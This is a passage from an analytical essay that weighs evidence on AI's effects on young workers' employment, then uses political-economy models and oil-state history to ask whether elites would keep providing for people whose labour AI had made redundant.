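Some rival explanations can be ruled out fairly well. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and this figure hardly changes after allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and could have made employers cautious. The result also holds when technology firms or computer occupations are left out, so it does not depend on the technology industry, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped.

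Researchers disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used job postings and online professional profiles, and found that the link weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found a link, so the disagreement may come from the different data.

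Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point decline shrinks to about 9 points. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment shrinks the decline from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It's hard to know which figure to trust. If AI harms graduates because it replaces what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If something else has harmed graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is right.

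There is evidence both for and against a cause specific to graduates. All4Ed (2026) cites research by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which found that young graduates' chances of finding a job had been falling for decades before AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among occupations that mostly employ people without degrees, which such a cause would not explain.

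The timing also complicates the case for AI as the cause. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, since many people in them could work from home. Young workers' relative position in these occupations rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the fall had roughly erased the pandemic gain. The remaining 17 points or so came later, which fits an effect of AI, but ChatGPT can hardly have changed hiring in its first few weeks. The Digital Economy Lab reports that with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

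Perhaps the most serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. ADP's clients are larger than the typical firm, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study, that the mismatch between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that changes to the survey's weights explain part of it. They also acknowledge that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more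 sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

Recent figures for young women are consistent with a general slowdown in hiring, not only an effect of AI. In the year to mid-2026, their employment fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. That is a difference of 1.8 points, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since ChatGPT came out. Among young men the difference narrowed less, from 5.2 points to 4.2. One year of data is weak evidence, however, because the least exposed fifth has only about 6% of the sample's workers.

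*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines AI exposure by college major instead of by occupation. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, employment fell by 5 percentage points at first and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors, which may not have been the work they had trained for. These figures cover only the start of their careers, so it is unclear whether the effects will last.

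Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That still seems fair about whether AI is the cause, but it is harder to defend about whether young people in fields exposed to AI are doing worse, since payroll records and Census Bureau research both indicate that they are.

### Studies that find little change overall

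The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how the mix of occupations across the whole economy had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in occupations highly exposed to AI should have fallen. It stayed steady, as did the shares with medium and low exposure, and the unemployed were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The mix was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

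The Yale researchers say their method could miss a small fire on the stove but would notice if the house were burning down. The effect in the Stanford study is small enough for that method to miss, so both studies can be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 7% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them had exposed jobs, so the 19% shortfall amounts to less than 1% of total employment. The Yale data also stop in the summer of 2025, before another year of rapid improvement in AI.

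Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark tested for effects on people who already had jobs. It covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 firms in 2023 and 2024 and found no significant effect of AI tools on wages or hours, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. This is good evidence that AI was not yet reducing employees' pay or hours in those years, but the study can't show much about people whom employers never hired, and the tools of 2023 could do far less work on their own than later ones. According to the same blog, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed American workers by March 2026. However, unemployment is a poor measure of missed hiring, for the reasons given earlier.

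Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the reverse of the Stanford pattern. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of actual Claude use. After 2023, real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations was 6.7% lower, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms keep the gains from AI by holding down pay. But the effect was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and absent among top earners. That is surprising if AI is the cause, because so much AI use is in programming and other well-paid office work. Low-paid workers' wage growth may have slowed after 2023 for other reasons. The study also averages over whole occupations, so it could miss a fall in employment among the youngest workers.

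### The missing white-collar jobs

Another way to look for people who were never hired is to compare the number of jobs with the number expected. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, did this for white-collar work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment would have reached about 33.4 million if it had continued along its 2005–2019 path. It was about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs.

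The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which past trend is used as the baseline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put it at 2.3 million using the trend from 2010 to 2019. Those years were a long recovery, whereas a trend that starts in 2005 rises more slowly because it includes the financial crisis. The Chicago Fed's *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2023) criticised the same kind of calculation for the whole economy. Total employment was then more than five million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, but the article called that number inflated because the trend was unrealistic. Old trends are an even worse guide now that the labour force is shrinking.

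White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), these office-based sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade before April 2023 and then lost an average of 19,000 a month. A shortage of workers cannot easily explain why white-collar employment shrank while the rest of the economy added jobs.

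Still, the decline began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic probably contributed. Some employers may also have cut staff because they expected AI to do the work later. The total doesn't show how much each of these contributed. The report's figures on job advertisements are a little more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed.

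Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that the gap in job postings between the most and least AI-exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September. The gap could narrow again, but a series that moves this much in two months is weak evidence of a lasting trend in either direction.

### Jobs that change instead of disappearing

A firm might stop hiring copywriters and hire electricians instead, which shifts its demand for labour to different jobs. Or it might keep hiring copywriters but change the job, asking them to meet clients and check drafts that AI produces. Counts of employees by occupation would show the first response but not the second.

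Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, tried to measure both. They sampled about 9.4 million of the 188 million online job advertisements that appeared in the United States between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to extract the tasks in each advertisement and assess whether current AI could greatly reduce the time those tasks took. Average exposure to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

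From the third quarter of 2023, hiring for different jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, changes to the tasks within jobs for about 39%, and the combination of the two for the rest. For senior jobs, about 71% of the change came from hiring for different jobs. For junior jobs, it came from more of a mix of the two, so young people may face both fewer openings and different work in the openings that remain.

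This is some evidence that people are moving to tasks that machines do less well, the process that Acemoglu and Restrepo credit with protecting labour in the past. However, the study measures what job advertisements contain, not how many people firms hired, and AI has made advertisements a less reliable guide to hiring because employers can now post jobs they have little intention of filling. The protection might also be temporary if AI learns to do the added tasks too.

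### The 47% figure and newer projections

In 2013, Frey and Osborne published the best-known projection about automation. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, in the sense that technology could do the work. Many people misread this as a prediction that nearly half of all workers would lose their jobs.

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements and on data about how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation needed, and used it to score 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but said they had not tried to estimate how many would be. That would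 have required assumptions about wages, the cost of machines, regulation and new kinds of work.

These exposure measures did not predict high unemployment, so low unemployment in 2026 does not refute them. A more basic weakness is that they give each occupation a single score, as most later measures do. Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed score cannot capture what happens when employers change what the job involves.

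In *Workforce in motion*, published in September by the consultancy McKinsey's research institute, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) conclude that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, they estimate that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations, or about 6% of today's labour force, may need to find a different kind of work. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly firms adopt automation and how that affects their demand for labour.

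Many of the displaced workers would find it hard to move into growing jobs. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. About 60% of the growing employment is in the best-paid two fifths, especially in health care, construction and management, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Only about one in seven displaced workers could move with little or no retraining, and almost half would have no established path. This is close to Harari's second route to uselessness, in which jobs exist but people like his truck driver cannot get into them.

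McKinsey's optimism about the total number of jobs depends on people remaining the better or cheaper choice in the growing occupations. Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 rests on a similar assumption about the occupations that take in displaced office workers. Robots that could do building and care work cheaply would undermine both projections. So would AI that could do most of a manager's work, which might not require robots.

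Forecasts for 2027 alone are much less alarming. Carbonaro reports that J.P. Morgan expects employers to add at least 137,000 jobs a month, with unemployment near 4.1%. The Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters gives 62,800 jobs a month and 4.3%, and the Congressional Budget Office gives 31,000 and 4.5%. The job growth forecasts differ more than fourfold, but the unemployment forecasts differ by only 0.4 percentage points. When the labour force barely grows, the unemployment rate is a very poor indicator of how many jobs employers are creating.

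### Telling slow adjustment from mass redundancy

In a slow adjustment, AI would take over some work, but people would eventually find other jobs that pay a living wage. Those other jobs would also be disappearing or paying less and less if mass redundancy were beginning. Either could begin with a drop in hiring for junior office jobs, so the evidence so far is compatible with both, although they should look different later.

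| What to watch | Slow adjustment | Start of mass redundancy | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in exposed occupations | Stay low while hiring adjusts | Rise and keep rising | Young workers' separation rates have fallen |
| Experienced workers | Keep their jobs | Fall behind as young workers have | No comparable gap |
| Graduates who started badly | Catch up within a few years | Remain jobless or badly paid | Lower employment and pay at first |
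| Occupations with little AI exposure | Absorb people at steady pay | Become overcrowded, and pay falls | Growing since 2022, but weaker for young women in the past year |

The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be a good overall measure, since few people of that age are retired or still studying. But it also falls in an ordinary recession, when firms cut jobs because they sell less, so economists would need to look at output as well. If AI were making people redundant, employment could fall while output and profits grew, and employment would not recover when demand did.

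*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) already provides better data on layoffs, using unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed California workers with degrees. If this spread to other states and to experienced workers, it would be a clear change from the pattern in the ADP data. But people generally need an earnings record to claim unemployment insurance, so the claims will miss graduates who never got a first job. To find them, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, from university into work or out of the labour force.

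Researchers also need to know which firms use AI, and for what. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't may not isolate its effect on jobs, because thriving firms may be more likely to adopt it and a firm may stop hiring before it has installed anything. Brookings calls on Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers to release detailed usage data, as Anthropic has done. The most useful data would show when a firm had handed a whole workflow to AI, because that is when it might stop needing the people who did the work.

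Even good data might give little warning of a collapse. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse. Several more years of high employment would suggest that no collapse had begun, but would not rule out a later one.

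## Why rulers and owners provide for people they could ignore

Step 3 of the scenario is the claim that the powerful would have little reason to provide for people whose labour they no longer needed. Its supporters rely on arguments about incentives. One account of why the powerful provide for anyone today emphasises the money people bring in, another emphasises the trouble they can cause, and the two lead to different conclusions.

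### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the argument from money in The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays. They assume that states, companies and other large organisations look after people out of self-interest rather than kindness, because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting.

On this account, self-interest explains much of what makes rich countries good to live in. A state funded by taxes on its people's work collects more when they are more productive, so it pays for schools, roads, reliable courts and a safety net that lets people risk starting a business. Companies have similar reasons to treat valuable workers well. Silicon Valley firms gave programmers stock options, free gourmet meals and a laundry service because an unhappy programmer could leave for a competitor.

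AI that replaced labour would remove the financial reason to provide for people. Companies would earn profits from machines, the state would tax those companies, and money spent on educating people would bring neither a return. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to staff the government and the army. AI would not run out, and it could eventually do that work too.

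Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold if taxes on AI companies came to supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%). In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. But a rise to the level of oil revenue in Norway would show only that the incentive had changed, because Norway still provides for its people very well.

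The argument also weakens the hope that a preference for human services will preserve jobs. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but somebody has to pay the teachers. Parents without incomes could not, and the state would no longer profit from educating their children. Jobs in services that the rich buy for themselves would be safer.

*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and concludes that governments should pass it before they lose their incentive to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that firms and individuals have less reason to develop skills they expect machines to take over, so the incentive to invest in people might also fade early.

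The intelligence curse is most convincing as an argument about spending that a ruler expects to earn back. It does not show that rulers would stop providing for people entirely, because people could still vote or revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI would let states detect nearly all serious threats, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They could be wrong about surveillance and weapons even if AI replaced every worker.

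### Workers, customers and soldiers

Workers can also put pressure on a government by refusing to work, as Harari's drivers could. In Venezuela, managers of the state oil company organised a strike that crippled the economy for two months from December 2002, although President Hugo Chávez controlled the government and had rewritten the constitution. Workers would lose this leverage along with their jobs, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a substitute for it. Some of that leverage might pass to the few people an AI economy still needed, such as the engineers who keep data centres running, but they would not necessarily use it on behalf of everyone else.

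People also matter to companies as customers, which gives the owners in Frase's rentist society a reason to hand out money. That reason is weaker than it looks, because if a company pays $100 in tax and the recipient spends it all there, the company gets its $100 back but has given away $100 worth of goods. It gains only if its machines would otherwise have stood idle or if somebody else paid the tax. Owners could instead produce for one another. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, computing power and robots to keep their value because the powerful would want them for their own projects, from defence to colonising Mars.

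Armies have also given ordinary people leverage. Many countries became democracies after wars, as Germany did after the First World War, plausibly because citizens have unusual power while they are armed and the state needs them. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine cite an older example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and when it spread, power became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power or disperse it, depending on whether only states and large companies could obtain them.

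### Pay, repress or share power

The best-known formal model of why elites make concessions comes from Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In the model, a rich elite governs and the poor have no vote, but the poor can revolt. The elite can respond by giving them money, repressing them or letting them vote. If total income is 1, the choice between paying and repressing depends on three numbers:

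- θ (theta) is the share of income that goes to the rich.
- μ (mu) is the share of income that a revolution would destroy.
- κ (kappa) is the share of their own income that the rich lose if they use repression.

A revolution always succeeds in the basic model. The rich lose everything, and the poor divide the remaining 1 − μ. Without a revolution or any help, the poor have 1 − θ, so they have a reason to revolt when θ is greater than μ.

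Suppose that θ is 0.9 and μ is 0.5. The poor have 0.1 and could get 0.5 by revolting. If taxation wastes nothing and the poor trust the rich to keep their promises, the rich can buy peace by paying them 0.4, which leaves the rich with 0.5. Repression avoids the payment, but the rich lose a share κ of what they have. If κ is 0.6, they keep 40% of their 0.9, or 0.36, so they prefer to pay. If κ is 0.1, they keep 0.81, so they repress.

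In general, the rich repress when (1 − κ)θ > μ, or equivalently when κ < 1 − μ/θ, which is about 0.44 in this example. Repression is less attractive because it can fail, as it did in Romania in December 1989, when the army sided with the demonstrators. Even with κ at 0.1, the rich would prefer to pay if repression had more than about a 38% chance of ending in revolution.

### Where automation and surveillance enter

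Automation raises θ. In a later chapter, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor own nothing except their labour, which makes θ the share of income that goes to capital and land. The fall in the labour share that growth models predict under full automation is therefore a rise in θ. If θ were 0.4, near the top of the historical range for capital's share in developed countries, and μ were 0.5, the poor would have no reason to revolt, but automation could give them one. The rich would also accept more costly repression, because they would have more to lose by paying. The threshold for κ rises from about 0.17 when θ is 0.6 to 0.5 when θ is 1.

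In the model, surveillance lowers κ if it helps a small police force find and arrest organisers. If it stops people from organising in the first place, it makes revolt more costly, which raises μ. The invented cases below show how much the difference matters.

| Case | θ | μ | κ | What the rich do | What the rich keep | What the poor have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Pay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
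| Labour becomes worthless | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Pay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repression becomes cheap | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Repress | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Revolt becomes more costly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Pay less | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Revolt becomes hopeless | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Worthless labour and cheap repression | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Repress | 0.9 | 0 |

In this model, people whose labour is worthless still receive half of all income, because the rich are paying to avoid a revolution, not to keep a workforce. If repression is cheap, the rich stop paying. How badly the poor then suffer depends on whether their labour is still needed, since workers still earn wages under repression and people without work have nothing. Surveillance that makes revolt hopeless also ends the payments, without any visible crackdown.

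If the model is right, the third and fourth steps of the scenario are in the wrong order. Rulers who fear an uprising would keep supporting redundant people until suppressing them became cheap. Cheap surveillance and force would therefore help remove the rulers' reasons to provide for these people, as well as control the unrest that followed.

Losing their jobs would still change how much of a threat people posed. Acemoglu and Robinson count strikes among the threats that win concessions, although their formal model includes only revolution. People without jobs cannot strike, but they have less to lose by rebelling. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) treats revolt as more likely when this is true of the poor, for example in a recession. Mass unemployment could therefore make riots more common.

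Mass redundancy could also make repression less damaging to the economy. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that violence harms industry more than farming, because factories depend on suppliers, skilled workers and complex business relationships, while land survives disorder fairly well. Violence may do the most damage where wealth depends on people's skills, because it can kill the people who have them. An automated economy would have few workers to kill or frighten away, so repression would do less damage. But it would also depend on chip factories, data centres and power lines that saboteurs could attack. Acemoglu and Robinson describe their ideas about violence and wealth as tentative and untested even for ordinary economies.

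Their account of history also has rivals. In the lecture *Institutional Change and Democratization*, Acemoglu (2019) says that most countries that became democratic in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America did so amid social unrest. But elites may also have had other motives. Acemoglu mentions a theory by Galor and Moav in which elites extended the vote as part of a profitable investment in workers' skills. If Galor and Moav are right, redundancy would remove much of the motive, as Drago and Laine fear, but it would leave the motive in place if elites mainly feared revolution. Acemoglu says that some evidence supports the role of revolutionary threats but that much work remains.

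### Why promises fail and votes can help

The poor have good reason to doubt that the rich will keep paying, a doubt the worked example left out. Opportunities to revolt are usually brief, because they depend on a war, an economic crisis or a rare moment when people manage to organise. Once the danger passes, the rich can stop paying. People who hold all the power cannot easily bind themselves to share their wealth later, which is known as the commitment problem.

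In a dynamic version of the model, the poor can threaten the rich only in some years. Suppose that in the starting case the rich are a tenth of the population and pay only when threatened. The most they can offer in a year with a threat is equal incomes. If people value next year's income at 95% of this year's, the poor accept that offer only if the chance of a new threat in any later year is at least 47%. If threats are rarer, they prefer to revolt while they can. The rich can credibly promise somewhat more if they expect that breaking their word would cause a revolution at the next opportunity, but Acemoglu shows that there is still a limit.

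The vote can solve the problem because it lasts longer than a riot, so citizens can set taxes even in quiet years. Democracy is hard to reverse, partly because people build organisations around it and will fight to keep them. After Britain's Second Reform Act extended the vote in 1867, for example, the Conservative and Liberal parties built national networks to win over the new voters.

Democracy usually costs the rich more than a temporary payment, so in the model they grant it only if the poor do not believe their promises and repression is too expensive. Suppose κ is 0.5 in the starting case, and taxes under democracy would leave the rich with 0.4. If the poor believe their promises, the rich pay and keep 0.5. If the poor do not, the rich have to choose between keeping 0.4 under democracy and 0.45 under repression, so distrust alone leads them to repress.

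This is also why democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality in the model. The poor do not threaten revolution when inequality is low, and when it is very high, the rich prefer repression because they would lose so much in a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson report that two studies from 2004 found tentative support for this pattern. If it holds, automation could make an unequal dictatorship too unequal for its rulers to give up power peacefully.

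Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that elites accept democracy more readily when its rules protect them. The Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet considered using force to stay in power after losing a plebiscite, but he let the country become a democracy, partly because he had written electoral rules that gave conservatives more seats than their votes justified. If the rules favour the rich too much, however, democracy no longer gives the poor what they would have revolted to get.

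The commitment problem would be severe for people whom AI had made redundant. If they expected automated policing to end their ability to revolt, a promise of a lifelong income would mean little unless they kept some other power to enforce it. Citizens of democracies already have that power in the vote, but an elite might be able to take it away or make it ineffective without a coup. In the model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), elites who still need majority approval have a reason to keep the public divided, and AI lowers the cost of doing so through persuasion.

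### Rulers who need only a few supporters

Rulers can buy off some of the poor without helping the rest. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008), Bueno de Mesquita and the political scientist Alastair Smith criticise Acemoglu and Robinson for leaving out this possibility. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own model extends selectorate theory, which explains a leader's policies by the number of people whose support the leader needs.

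The selectorate is everyone who has a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. In a country with a directly elected president, the selectorate is nearly all adults, and the winning coalition is about half of them. The leader of a military junta may need the support of only a small group of officers.

The cheapest way to keep the coalition loyal depends on its size. A leader with $1 billion to spend could give 1,000 supporters $1 million each. If there were 10 million supporters, each would get only $100, so the leader would do better to spend the money on something everyone can use, such as clean water or national defence. Democracies provide more for ordinary people because their leaders need the support of more of them. This reasoning applies whether or not those people have jobs, since an unemployed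 person's vote counts as much as an employed person's.

People's work matters when a leader with a small coalition faces a possible revolution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that the leader can provide more public goods, so that people have less reason to rebel. The leader can instead make it harder for people to organise by restricting what they call coordination goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. But people also use these freedoms to do business, so suppressing them reduces production and tax revenue.

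How much revenue the leader loses through suppression depends on how much of it comes from taxing people's work. If suppression reduced people's taxable output by 20%, a government that gets 90% of its revenue from taxing their work would lose 18% of its revenue, while one that gets 10% that way would lose 2%. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call revenue that needs little of the population's labour, such as oil income or foreign aid, "free resources". They find that governments with such revenue tend to respond to revolutionary threats by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while governments without it tend to provide more public goods and democratise.

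Income from AI could work in the same way, which strengthens the argument for the intelligence curse. People's labour would matter both because it pays for their schools and because a government that depends on it damages its own finances by repressing them. The comparison with oil is imperfect, since censorship could also hamper the engineers and companies that produce the AI income. A ruler might solve that problem by giving them special privileges.

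Rulers worry about rival elites as well as the public. Alastair Smith (2023) finds that which way institutions change depends on which group is the greater threat. When both threats are high, institutions become very unstable, and it is hard to predict whether they will become more or less democratic.

### Conscience, law and philanthropy

An obvious objection to all these models is that they assume the powerful are mostly selfish. People with power may value democracy, obey laws that cost them money or not want others to starve. Acemoglu and Robinson consider this possibility by adding a benefit that the rich get from living in a democracy, apart from any effect on their income. If the benefit is large enough, the rich democratise even when nobody threatens them.

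However, the benefit has to outweigh what democracy costs the rich, and that cost rises with inequality. Suppose again that taxes under democracy would leave them with 0.4. Democracy costs them 0.2 if they start with 0.6, but 0.5 if automation has raised their share to 0.9. Values strong enough to make them accept democracy before automation might therefore not be strong enough afterwards.

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives but argue that incentives usually prevail in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and that industrial societies later came to need educated workers and prosperous consumers. This is good evidence that technology shapes societies over centuries, but it gives little idea of how quickly a modern welfare state would decay, if it did.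 People who lost their jobs in the 2030s would care much more about the few decades after that than about a trend lasting centuries.

Laws can slow a government's attempt to cancel people's benefits because courts, parties and civil servants may resist it, and officials may refuse unlawful orders. This resistance protects redundant people only while the government still needs those officials, or while someone else can enforce the courts' decisions.

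*AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of whom expect to become extremely rich, are exploring ways to give money away. This is evidence that at least some of the people who gain from AI want to share their wealth. But philanthropy gives people a weaker claim to that money than taxes and legal entitlements would, because donors can choose who benefits and stop at any time, and recipients cannot vote them out.

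### When provision costs almost nothing

The argument that elites would provide for others out of altruism is much stronger if AI creates abundance. If AI made the economy 20 times larger with the same population, giving everyone half of today's average income would cost only 2.5% of output. Even a mild dislike of seeing people starve might be enough for the rich to pay that, and paying could also be cheaper than maintaining a police state.

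Drago and Laine agree that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable even after they lost power. They doubt it would make the arrangement secure, because neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. Geopolitical tensions have risen sharply in recent years even though the world is richer than ever. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might also fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI.

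The argument from competition is fairly weak when support costs 2.5% of output, because a state could pay that and still invest nearly as much as its rivals. It is stronger if land or energy runs short, because supporting people would then cost far more. It is also stronger in wartime, when a government may judge that even a small disadvantage threatens its survival.

A payment of 2.5% would prevent hunger, but Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests it might not prevent revolt. The poor in the model compare what they have with what they could seize, and they value every extra dollar equally, however rich they already are. Real people with comfortable lives may be much less willing to risk prison or death for a larger share. If so, a small payment could keep the peace for a long time. But people who accept it and lose the ability to revolt, strike or vote could do little if the owners later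 spent the money on something else.

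## Evidence from oil states and from people who do not work

No government has yet ruled a population whose labour was worthless, but some have needed very little of their people's labour. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Oil states are the closest observed case to step 3 of the scenario, and their treatment of citizens varies widely from one state to another. Rich democracies also provide evidence, because they spend large sums on pensioners, children and disabled people who do no paid work.

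### How oil income can keep a dictator in power

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes the usual explanation of how oil hinders democracy. Oil gives the government a large income that does not come from taxes. The ruler uses this income to keep taxes low and public spending high, which weakens the demand for democracy. The ruler also uses it to buy the loyalty of the armed forces, who silence the remaining opposition.

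*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the literature, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. It also found that, under certain conditions, petroleum is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. *The Political Challenge of Escaping the Resource Curse* (Karl, 2007) attributes these outcomes to the political arrangements that develop around oil, not to the oil itself. Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* describes how five very different countries, Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia, chose similar paths during the oil booms of the 1970s, with similarly disappointing results.

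A ruler who keeps taxes low and spending high is providing for people, even if the aim is to keep them quiet. Evidence that oil prolongs dictatorship therefore shows that people lose political power, but not that rulers neglect them.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Oil countries may be autocratic for reasons other than oil. A badly run state, for example, might fail both to develop other industries, which leaves it dependent on oil, and to become democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, tried to remove such differences by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in only eight, tended to rise in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no evidence that resource income reduces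 democracy in statistical models covering up to 163 countries.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that following oil countries alone cannot show the effect of oil. Those countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised much more.

They also objected that governments controlled little oil money for most of the two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

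From 1940 to 1980, major oil producers, those with more than $500 of oil income per person, became democratic at a rate of about 1.9% a year, and other countries at about 1.7%. From 1981 to 2002, the rate fell to 0.7% for major producers and rose to 3.5% for other countries. At the later rates, a major producer would have about a 14% chance of becoming democratic within 20 years, and another country about a 51% chance.

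Andersen and Ross think nationalisation caused this change, but say they cannot prove it without better data. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one of their models, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. They think their models understate the effect because they average dictatorships together with democracies, which oil seems not to affect.

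Andersen and colleagues provide a further test with a study of 36 countries where oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Until the peak, the countries' democracy scores followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after the peak, the scores were about 9 percentage points above that trend, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue started to fall a year after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Governments could not easily predict when production would peak, so it is less likely that they had already changed course for other reasons. If the same logic applied to AI, people might wait a long time for their political power to return, because AI income need not run out.

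### Why Oman built schools

Some scholars of oil states expect rulers with oil money to buy off the population. Others, including Acemoglu and Robinson, expect them to keep the money, because rulers gain little from a productive population and educated citizens may cause trouble. Eibl and Hertog point out in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) that there are examples of both.

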